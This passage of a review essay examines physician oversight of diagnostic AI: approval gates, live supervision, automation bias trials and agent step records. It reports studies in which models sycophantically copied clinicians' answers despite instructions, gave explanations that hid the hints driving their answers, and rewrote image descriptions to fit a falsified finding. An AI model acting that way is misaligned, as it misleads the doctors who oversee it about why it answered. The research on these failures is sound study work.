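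Part of this difference may be an artefact. g-AMIE's lists began with higher ratings, so they had less room to rise and more to fall. Ratings also vary partly by chance, so a very high first score tends to be followed by a lower one even when nothing important has changed. This effect, known as regression to the mean, would make edits seem to worsen good drafts and improve poor ones. Vedadi and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

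The overseers and the raters may also have wanted different things from a note. Many edits only shortened g-AMIE's text, for example by deleting its reasons for ranking one condition above another. Some overseers were thinking about billing or the next clinician to read the record, since the simulation did not specify the care setting. Vedadi and colleagues point to a similar problem in emergency departments, where agreement between raters on a standard measure of note quality fell sharply once scribes began writing the notes.

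Some useful edits would not show up in a rating of the diagnosis. g-AMIE's notes contained invented or misremembered details about as often as the clinicians' did, and the overseers consistently corrected them. These errors can matter, as when one g-AMIE note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Overseers also added escalations, which are instructions to seek a higher level of care. These additions were needed because g-AMIE omitted necessary escalations more often than it recommended unnecessary ones.

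In one scenario, an actor played a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain. When g-AMIE asked near the end of the interview whether it had missed anything, she said that her vomit had twice looked like coffee grounds, which can mean bleeding in the stomach. g-AMIE told her that a doctor would review the information and that she would receive instructions by email. Its draft recommended an urgent camera examination of the stomach and a drug to reduce acid. The overseer added a warning to go to hospital without waiting for the examination if the vomiting returned.

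For a real patient, that warning could matter more than any change to the list of diagnoses. The case also shows two limits of the gate. The overseer knew about the possible bleeding only because the patient volunteered it, whereas the nurse practitioner or physician assistant who interviewed the same character had asked about blood directly. Also, because g-AMIE could not give advice, a patient with a possible emergency had to wait for a doctor to open the file. A clinic using such a gate would need a faster route for those patients.

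The effect of editing also varied across parts of the plan. Overseers tended to worsen g-AMIE's choice of tests, one of its strengths, and improve its follow-up arrangements, one of its weaknesses. This is consistent with doctors' changes helping most where the system performs worst. It also suggests that an approval step might work better if it directed doctors' attention to the parts the system handles worst and did not invite them to rewrite the whole plan.

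Raters considered the overseer's final decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and in 43.3% they objected to the overseer's edits to the message. They still rated the overall result favourably in 68.3% of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 35.0% of the physicians' and 43.3% of the other group's. The supervised system's lead over supervised clinicians therefore seems to come mostly from the interview and the draft rather than the supervision.

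Vedadi and colleagues expect trained overseers with better tools to do better, and they regard their results as a lower bound on what such a system can achieve. That is reasonable as far as training goes, but in other respects the simulation may have made human review look better than it would in practice. The overseers knew they were in a study, and they could not defer to the AI system because they did not know which drafts it had written. A doctor in a busy clinic would know, and trials of automation bias suggest that this knowledge can affect judgement. The 60 text conversations with actors do not show how these influences combine in real care, but they do show that an experienced doctor can take the task seriously and still approve a good draft without improving it.

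### When review makes a diagnosis more accurate

A reviewer can correct a wrong diagnosis, but can also replace a right one. Whether review helps depends on three quantities:

- *e* is the system's error rate, the share of its diagnoses that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects.
- *f* is the share of correct diagnoses that the reviewer spoils.

Before review, a fraction 1 − *e* of the diagnoses are right. The reviewer adds *e* × *d* by correcting errors and takes away (1 − *e*) × *f* by spoiling correct answers. Accuracy therefore rises only if:

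*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a system is right in 80% of cases and its reviewer makes 10% of the correct answers wrong. Out of 1,000 patients, the system gets 800 right and 200 wrong. The reviewer makes 80 of the 800 correct answers wrong, so they must correct more than 80 of the 200 errors (40%) for review to improve overall accuracy.

Now suppose a better system is right 95% of the time, and a more careful reviewer wrongly changes only 5% of its correct answers. Of 1,000 diagnoses, 950 are right and 50 are wrong. The reviewer wrongly changes 47.5 correct diagnoses on average, so review improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more than 95% of the 50 errors. Very few reviewers could do that. The table gives the share of errors a reviewer has to correct in other cases.

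| System's accuracy before review | Reviewer spoils 10% of correct answers | Reviewer spoils 5% | Reviewer spoils 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | more than 40% | more than 20% | more than 4% |
| 90% | more than 90% | more than 45% | more than 9% |
| 95% | impossible | more than 95% | more than 19% |
| 98% | impossible | impossible | more than 49% |

As a system improves, then, it becomes more important for the reviewer to leave correct answers alone. Dividing both sides of the condition by *e* × *f* shows that the ratio of *d* to *f* must exceed the odds that the system is right. g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, or odds of about 4.5 to 1. To raise that figure, an overseer would have to be at least 4.5 times as likely to fix a wrong diagnosis as to spoil a right one. The published results do not show whether the overseers did this, because they include changes in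 a quality rating but not the number of diagnoses that went from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

An experiment with planted errors gives a better estimate of *d*. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* explains that Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply, and that four of the replies contained errors. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies a *d* of only 25% to 35%. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. All but one sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics.

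Researchers at Mass General Brigham found in a separate study that 7% of AI-drafted replies would be unsafe if a doctor sent them unedited. If physicians caught 25% to 35% of these, review would increase the share of safe replies only if physicians made fewer than about 2% to 2.6% of the safe drafts unsafe. This rough calculation combines two studies that define errors differently, and replying to a message is easier than checking a diagnosis. But it suggests that when most drafts are already safe, even a low rate of reviewer mistakes could cancel the benefit of review.

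The formula treats *d* and *f* as fixed, although a doctor who has approved fifty good drafts in a row may read the next one less closely. It also does not distinguish between errors that show in the file and errors that come from a question nobody asked. Finally, it leaves out the follow-up consultation, which lets a reviewer who has doubts postpone the answer instead of replacing it. A reviewer who uses that option well can prevent errors they could not have corrected from the file alone, though each unnecessary follow-up takes time and delays care.

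A larger objection is that the formula counts every error equally. Suppose the system that is right 95% of the time handles 1,000 cases, and its reviewer corrects 10 of its 50 errors but makes 19 of its 950 correct answers wrong. Accuracy falls to 94.1%. But if each corrected error was a missed emergency with a harm of 20 units, and each new error only led to an unnecessary test with a harm of 1 unit, the review prevented 200 units of harm and caused 19, so by that measure it was well worth having. (All these numbers are invented.)

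This is the best argument for keeping a gate that does not raise accuracy, and the escalations that g-AMIE's overseers added give it some support. But it needs evidence that reviewers catch dangerous errors in particular, because they can also introduce them, for instance by deleting an urgent referral that seems excessive. To find out whether its gate works, a hospital should record which errors its doctors correct, which they introduce, and how serious each one is, since the percentage of drafts they approve doesn't show this.

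Some people value requiring physician approval because it leaves a licensed physician accountable for the advice, a reason unrelated to accuracy. Whether it is fair to hold the physician accountable when the review adds little is a question of liability.

### Live supervision of real patients

The first AMIE study with real patients used a different kind of control. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who had booked urgent-care appointments at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit. At the end of the chat, AMIE told the patient about possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician, without a physician approving these statements first.

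Instead, a physician watched every chat live by video call with a shared screen. Seven internists took turns in this role. They could stop the chat if the patient asked, or if they saw an immediate risk of harm to someone, serious distress caused by the AI, or the potential for clinical harm. After the chat, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

g-AMIE shows the patient no advice until a doctor has read the case. With live supervision, the patient may see a wrong statement for a few minutes, but the doctor can intervene and ask about a missing symptom during the interview, which gives the doctor more influence over the inquiry. Live supervision also occupies a physician for the whole conversation, in addition to the one who later sees the patient, so a clinic seems unlikely to adopt it to save time.

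The supervisors made no safety stops, meaning that nothing met the criteria for ending a chat, but they spoke up three times. They did so once to ask about symptoms that could have indicated an emergency but did not, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE when it said that a past operation was still to come.

One hundred chats are also too few to rule out rare harms. If one chat in 100 had a problem serious enough to require a stop, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in 100 chats, and if the true rate were one in 1,000, that chance would be 90%. As a rule of thumb, when an event has not occurred in *n* attempts, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 divided by *n*, with 95% confidence, which is 3% here. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent-care visits during the study, so a 3% rate would have meant more than 40 stops if every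 patient had used AMIE. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 chats without a stop, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

Even the 3% applies only to patients like those in the study. Brodeur and colleagues excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, needed emergency care or lacked a laptop or desktop computer. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients. They also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have discouraged them from testing the system or arguing with it. Halfway through, the researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow. They expected little loss of performance, but each version was tested with only about 50 patients, so the stop rate for either one alone could be as high as almost 6%.

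The study had a single arm, so every patient used AMIE and there was no comparison group. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that it cannot support numerical claims about AMIE's benefits over ordinary care. If a patient had got worse after a chat, nobody could have known whether the same would have happened after an ordinary visit. The study also cannot show how safe AMIE is without a physician watching, since no patient used it that way.

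The study does offer an early estimate of AMIE's accuracy with real patients. AMIE's first choice matched the final diagnosis in 56% of the 98 patients who attended their appointment, and its list included the final diagnosis in 90%. These figures may be slightly too high, because no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 cases, and the treating clinicians had usually received AMIE's list before the visit, which may have influenced what they wrote in the record.

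A reviewer has many more errors to correct when a system is right 56% of the time than when it is right 82% of the time. By the formula above, a doctor who wrongly changes 10% of AMIE's correct answers would need to fix only about 13% of its errors to improve overall accuracy. The clinicians in Boston could also examine their patients and read their medical records, which AMIE could not, so they had independent grounds for disagreeing with it. Independent raters found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's, and similar in safety. The case for human review is therefore stronger here than in the g-AMIE simulation, where the overseer saw only a transcript and a note.

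AMIE's confidence did not predict its accuracy in the Boston data. Brodeur and colleagues found that its internal confidence estimates rose over the course of a conversation whether or not it was heading towards the right diagnosis. Confidence would therefore have been a poor guide for a clinic that wanted to save effort by having doctors review only the cases in which the system was unsure.

Review also requires someone to read the case. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, treating clinicians reported having no chance to look at AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. Study staff had to email these documents because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records, and a better connection would probably help. These patients still saw a clinician who could start afresh. If no appointment followed the approval step, the clinic would have to either delay the patient's advice when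 nobody had read the file or send it signed but unreviewed.

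## How AI advice changes a clinician's own judgement

A clinician who has read an AI system's list of diagnoses cannot examine the patient entirely afresh, because the listed conditions are already in mind. Researchers have studied this influence mostly with vignettes (short written case descriptions) accompanied by good or bad AI advice. A few studies, including a large trial in Kenya, were done in real care, and their results are harder to interpret.

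### Accepting too much advice, and too little

Anchoring occurs when the first opinion a person sees influences the judgement they form afterwards. For example, a doctor who first reads a system's suggestion that a 72-year-old with chest pain is having a heart attack may take a raised troponin level as confirmation, although a clot in the lung can raise it too. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough independent checking. The two often occur together, but a colleague's opinion can also anchor a doctor, and automation bias can make a doctor abandon a diagnosis they reached before seeing the computer's.

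*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists were much less accurate when AI suggestions were wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from a simulated AI system that they believed was a new product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers did better, but they still rated only 45.5% correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

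Doctors also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice, which some researchers call automation neglect. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk in which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. An AI model was more accurate than 78% of them by one standard measure, but seeing its output did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight.

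*First, do NOHARM* (2025) found something similar in a randomised study of written clinical consultations. Physicians with an AI assistant did modestly better than those without one, but worse than the leading models working alone. The chat transcripts contained many appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out of their answers. Adding all the assistant's recommendations to the physicians' answers would have scored higher than either set of answers alone, so each evidently contained things the other lacked.

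Telling the radiologists to trust AI less would have helped those reading mammograms, but it would probably have made those reading chest X-rays perform worse. Clinicians need to recognise when the AI's advice is wrong in a particular case, and trials that put deliberate errors in the advice test whether they can.

### What planted errors do to trained physicians

Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other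 half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the reasoning.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Simple difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
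| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The trial's unadjusted averages, 84.9% and 73.3%, are 11.6 points apart. The 14-point drop that people usually quote with them is a statistically adjusted estimate.

Both figures understate the loss on the cases with faulty advice, because they also include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted loss on the faulty ones was about 28 points. Physicians could also choose whether to consult the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group did. If the errors harmed only the physicians who consulted it, those physicians lost about 40 points on each faulty case. This is a rough calculation from a small trial, but it suggests that training and the freedom not to consult the system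 gave physicians little protection against its errors.

The trial does not show how much harm to expect in ordinary use, because a good system would not be badly wrong in half of its cases. If it gave bad advice in one case out of ten, and each error lowered the score by 28 points, the average loss would be 2.8 points. Both groups also had AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether physicians given faulty advice do worse than physicians given none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises some evidence that they do. In a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy below the unaided level.

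### Whether automation is to blame

Responding to the Pakistani trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so the trial's result is not specific to automation. On this view, the physicians might have done just as badly if the same errors had come from a senior colleague or a referral letter.

The trial cannot refute this, because it varied whether the advice was right but not its apparent source. The mammogram experiment didn't vary the apparent source either. To isolate automation bias, researchers would have to give doctors identical wrong advice and tell some that it came from a computer and others that it came from a specialist.

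The objection is a good one, and it affects the choice of remedy. Teaching doctors about AI's weaknesses should help if they defer to it because they overrate it. But if any plausible, confident mistake is hard to spot, teaching will help much less, and doctors will need a separate source of evidence about the case. The physicians' poor results after 20 hours of training fit the second explanation, although the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

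The reply is less reassuring to a hospital deciding whether to use such a system. Even if doctors are no more easily misled by a computer than by a person, a model can do more harm than a mistaken colleague because it can repeat the same mistake across the whole hospital.

### Showing doctors when to be suspicious

A follow-up trial tested a more specific warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the advice for both groups contained planted errors in three cases. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a red, orange or green light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9),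 so the true benefit could be large or barely noticeable.

The rating came from AI models, not from a doctor who had checked the case. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of the trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only if all three gave a rating of 100%. GPT-5.1 had also supplied the original advice, to which the researchers then added errors.

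Planted errors may be unusually easy for such a panel to catch, because the models had not made those mistakes themselves. A mistake that all three models share would be more dangerous, because the light could turn green beside a wrong diagnosis and make the doctor less careful. This is a realistic concern, since AMIE's confidence in the Boston study rose whether or not it was approaching the right answer. The trial shows that a reasonably accurate warning can help. Before relying on one, a hospital would need to know how often its lights are wrong about naturally occurring errors.

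### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

Another way to protect a doctor's judgement is to ask for it before showing the advice. Interest in asking first grew out of *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which found that giving physicians access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning on vignettes. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used only conventional resources. One suggested explanation was that the physicians did not know how to prompt the model well.

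In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians a version of GPT-4 with a more structured workflow. Twenty-seven saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other 43 first wrote their own answers using conventional resources, pasted them into the system along with the case, and then decided whether to revise them. For both groups, the system could produce a table comparing the physician's ideas with the AI's, with criticisms of each diagnosis.

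Physicians scored 85% on average when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using conventional resources alone. The AI alone scored 87%, though the paper's abstract gives 90%, which appears to be the rounded median. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points.

The 75% baseline comes from the second-opinion group's own answers before they saw the AI's. This is useful because it compares the same people on the same cases. But no group reconsidered its answers without AI, so part of the second-opinion group's improvement may have come from taking another look.

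The order mattered more for what Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on these than those who saw it second. In the second group, the score for these decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases after the physician read the AI's answer and fell in 12 (8%). All but one of the falls were by a single point on a four-point scale. The reverse happened in the g-AMIE simulation, where doctors' edits sometimes made the system's work worse.

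Anchoring can explain these results as well as the warnings about it. When the AI is usually better than the doctor, being drawn towards its answer raises the doctor's average score. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 52 studies from clinical settings, also found larger gains when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they made an initial judgement first. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones.

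A hospital may therefore have to give up a little average accuracy to get an independent human opinion. This could still be worthwhile. If the doctor writes down an answer before seeing the system's advice, the hospital can see where the two disagree and count how often each was right. The doctor also gets practice at reasoning unaided. When the doctor sees the advice first, agreement is much harder to interpret, because the doctor may have reached the same answer independently or may have followed the system.

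### When the AI follows the doctor

If the clinician goes first and the AI can see what they wrote, the clinician's answer can influence the AI's. Everett and colleagues examined a random sample of 58 cases, matched by vignette, in which the clinician had gone first in half and the AI in the other half. The AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the clinician-first cases and 3% of the AI-first cases. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

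Everett and colleagues conclude that the AI had anchored on the clinician's answer, despite instructions to disregard it. They connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Training on human ratings can encourage this tendency. The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample was small and the researchers chose this analysis after the trial. But the same vignettes appeared on both sides of the comparison, so easier cases cannot explain the difference.

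The 3% is itself surprising, because those clinicians had the AI's list in front of them when they wrote their own, yet in nearly every sampled case they named at least one condition not on it. They may have leaned towards the AI's answers, but they did not simply copy them.

A second opinion is most valuable when the first one is wrong. In an invented example, a doctor diagnoses 750 of 1,000 patients correctly, and an AI is right 85% of the time whether or not the doctor is. The AI would offer the correct diagnosis for about 212 of the 250 patients the doctor gets wrong, and miss 38. If the AI instead repeated the doctor's answer in half of all cases, it would offer the correct diagnosis for only about 106 of the 250, and miss 144. The doctor would also see the AI agree more often, and might feel more confident as a result.

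In an experiment, it is fairly simple to keep the AI's and the clinician's opinions independent. The AI can analyse the case in a separate session, and the software can reveal each opinion only after both are complete. This is harder with real records, because a referral letter or triage note often contains someone's working diagnosis. An agent that reads the whole record may anchor on that diagnosis before it asks its first question, and later present it as its own conclusion.

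### Whether the two together beat either alone

Doctors and AI systems could in principle correct each other. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of text vignettes in which combining the separate opinions of several people and several AI models gave the most reliable diagnoses, because the people and the models made different kinds of errors. In most clinical software, one doctor instead reads one system's advice and decides what to do with it, which seems to work less well.

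Liu and colleagues found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician using AI rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. In the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta cites an analysis of 52 studies, apparently the one by Liu and colleagues. He writes that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians without it, and that fewer than half of the clinician-AI teams did better than both the clinician and the AI working separately.

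More recent studies have had similar results. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed 8,723 judgements by clinicians in six settings. In all six, clinicians with AI support did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated meta-analysis that covers many fields besides medicine, found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Individual results varied widely, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular clinic.

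A trial that compares doctors using AI with doctors working alone can show whether AI improves doctors' diagnoses, but not whether the doctors' involvement makes the AI's answers better or worse.

In vignette studies, adding a doctor to a capable AI system does not automatically produce a better diagnosis, even when the doctor has all the information on the page. But this does not justify removing the doctor, because the AI "alone" starts with a case that a person has already written up, usually including the examination findings. The studies also score whether the answer is right, but do not test whether anyone noticed that the patient was frightened, misunderstood a question or would refuse the treatment.

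### Better decisions without better outcomes in Kenya

The most important evidence from real care comes from AI Consult, an assistant that OpenAI and Penda Health developed for clinics in Kenya. It runs in the background while a clinician writes notes and signals possible problems with a green, yellow or red alert. The clinician therefore forms a judgement before seeing the alert. Only the clinician sees it, and the clinician decides whether to act on it.

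In early results, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) found that clinicians with access to an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The clinics had to work to get staff to use it, which suggests that automation neglect can be a problem in practice as well as in the laboratory.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, then examined patient outcomes in a randomised trial. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who are mid-level practitioners, to work with or without the assistant. Epocrates reports that reviewers who did not know which officers had used it found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans in the AI group. But according to ReachMD, treatment failed within 14 days for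 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The better diagnoses may still have made a difference to patients. If the two groups were about the same size, each had only around 100 treatment failures. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a fall in failures of almost a fifth to a rise of more than a third, and the real range is wider because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Many people in primary care also recover within two weeks whether or not the diagnosis was exactly right, and some benefits of a correct diagnosis take longer to appear.

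Another possibility is that the assistant improved the written record more than the care. The reviewers could judge only what the officers had documented, and the software prompted the officers about that same documentation. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe and the decisions as better. The evidence for better decisions is good, but the evidence for safety is weaker because the trial was too small to rule out a modest rise in treatment failures.

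### When the system also chooses the evidence

Most of these experiments gave the doctor a complete case. Everett and colleagues note that their vignettes began after someone had taken the history, examined the patient and chosen the tests. A doctor who received bad advice could therefore still find evidence against it in the case. An agent's file may lack that evidence, as o3's did in the hand sanitiser case, so the doctor would be just as inclined to accept the wrong answer and have less reason to reject it.

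The vignette trials may therefore underestimate how much an agent can mislead its overseer, though they do not show by how much. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to automated advice more when it is harder to verify, which is consistent with this. Later evidence may not fully solve the problem, since Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions.

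The trials may also underestimate how much an agent can help, because the AI could not improve the file in any of them. The percentages from the advice studies may therefore be too high or too low for agents.

Two studies come closer to an overseer's situation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that offered suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient, and reported signs of overreliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* studied real care, in which patients used a chatbot before they saw a specialist. It compared the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not, and found no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets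 of notes.

The chatbot study calls this "compelling evidence" that the physicians did not adopt its output directly. The finding is reassuring, but "compelling" is too strong, because the notes could also look alike overall if the chatbot had influenced individual doctors in different directions, or if most had ignored it. A study of average differences would also not detect a single case in which a doctor stopped looking too early.

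Asking doctors to write down a diagnosis before seeing the system's is still sensible when the system is agentic, but it protects their judgement less than it does in a vignette trial. The doctor's first opinion would rest on answers and test results that the agent chose to collect. To judge the case independently, the doctor needs at least some evidence from elsewhere, such as a few minutes of unscripted conversation with the patient or a physical examination.

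## Whether a record of the agent's steps makes it checkable

The record of an agent's steps may contain some of the evidence a doctor needs to judge its diagnosis. A model that gives a single answer leaves the doctor with only a conclusion to accept or reject, but software can save each of an agent's steps, including the sources it retrieved, the results in the order they arrived and the options it rejected. The strongest technical argument that agentic systems increase human control is that a doctor can use this record to open a source or repeat a calculation.

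Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, give the example of a 24-year-old woman with a racing heartbeat and poorly controlled asthma. A model without tools recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. The agentic system started with the same drug, then checked her history, searched for guidance on adenosine in asthma and switched to verapamil, because adenosine can dangerously narrow the airways of such patients. A doctor who reads the record of these steps can look up the guidance and check whether it applies.

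Such a record mixes logged actions with stated reasons. The software can log the search and the guideline it returned at the time, and other people can verify both. The agent's explanation of why it changed the drug is text generated by a language model, and even a convincing explanation may not describe what produced the decision.

A record of an agent's steps could give doctors grounds to trust the system, help them catch an error in time, or help them work out afterwards how it happened. A record that does one of these may not do the others. Nearly all the evidence comes from examination questions, written cases and old hospital records. In the Boston study of real patients, Brodeur and colleagues gave the treating clinicians AMIE's transcript and a summary, but not its running record of hypotheses and missing information, so the study cannot show whether that record would have helped.

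### Trust in a visible process

Yan and colleagues asked three physicians from three American health systems to assess answers to 315 cases, which were taken mostly from medical examinations and textbooks and all required interpreting an image. The agentic system was OpenAI's o3 with tools such as literature search, calculators and image analysis. The researchers compared it with o3 without tools and with GPT-4o, an older model that answered without showing its reasoning. Without knowing which system was which, the physicians judged the reasoning of the two versions of o3, then ranked all three systems' final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them.

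The physicians preferred the agentic system's reasoning in 84.1% of cases. They ranked its answer first in 48.9%, compared with 32.1% for o3 without tools and 19.0% for GPT-4o. They most often trusted the system's reasoning because it cited literature or guidelines. When they rejected it, they usually said it was circular.

The agentic system answered only 34.9% of the cases correctly. When its answer was wrong, the physicians ranked that answer first in 23.9% of cases, compared with 27.4% for o3 without tools. Yan and colleagues call this over-reliance and warn that transparency alone cannot eliminate automation bias.

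The difference between 23.9% and 27.4% is small enough to be due to chance. The significant improvement the study reports is in a measure that combines over-reliance with the opposite mistake, distrusting a correct answer. The physicians failed to rank a correct answer first in 4.6% of cases for the agentic system and 52.9% for o3 without tools.

The ranking method also distorts both measures, because physicians had to rank exactly one answer first in every case. A physician necessarily counted as over-relying on an answer when all three were wrong, and as distrusting at least one version of o3 when both were right. The study is therefore good evidence that these physicians preferred a visible process, but it cannot show whether seeing the process helped them recognise a wrong answer.

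### Whether stated reasons explain the answer

Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Reading an explanation isn't enough to tell whether it is faithful, because, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out, an explanation can be complete and medically correct without having caused the answer. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing something in the case or the reasoning and observing the effect.

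*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical examination questions. When the researchers added a hint naming a wrong answer, the models chose that answer in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. However, the hints were cruder than a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter. They stated outright that the wrong option was correct, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat that as an instruction.

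In another test, Afolabi and colleagues removed, one at a time, the parts of the question that the models had quoted in their reasoning. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which they take as a sign that the models were often justifying answers after the fact. This evidence is weaker, because examination questions often contain several clues to the same disease, so a doctor who did reason from all of them might also give the same answer with one missing.

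Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical details instead of removing them. When they asked one model how to prevent *chronic* mountain sickness, it reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer as before. Across the models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of such changes neither appeared in the reasoning nor altered the answer. Two clinicians found the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of the edited questions they reviewed, so the unchanged answers are not a problem in themselves. The greater concern is that the reasoning often left out a changed fact, and that corrupting the reasoning barely affected accuracy. But most of these models were small, and the strongest current systems may do better.

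A pilot study of agents with tools illustrates why the distinction between actions and reasons matters. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) had four Claude models answer questions about medical images, then gave them a false finding. The most advanced model, Claude Opus 5, abandoned its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding came as a remark attributed to a radiologist, but in 1 of 13 when it came from an image-analysis tool.

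The new explanations almost never mentioned a conflict. In one case, the model first described a normally curved diaphragm, then described the curve as lost after the false remark, as if it had seen this in the image. A doctor who read only the second explanation would not know that anything had changed, but could see the reversal in a log containing the first answer, the false remark and the second answer. The study used only 20 images, and a language model judged the explanations, so the study's percentages are very uncertain.

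Telling the system to report what influenced its answer may help. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that 11 models mentioned influences on their answers only 20.7% of the time by default, but almost always when told to. A hospital could build that instruction into its software. Even so, a model's mention of a hint does not show how much the hint affected its answer. Researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites work arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

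### Decision2Care: recording choices instead of explanations

One way round unfaithful explanations is to build an agent that doesn't write any. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, describe a system called Decision2Care that makes every decision by choosing from a set of options:

1. The software gives a decision model the evidence collected so far and a fixed set of permitted actions, such as retrieving examination findings, ordering laboratory tests or making a final diagnosis.
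2. The model assigns a probability to each option.
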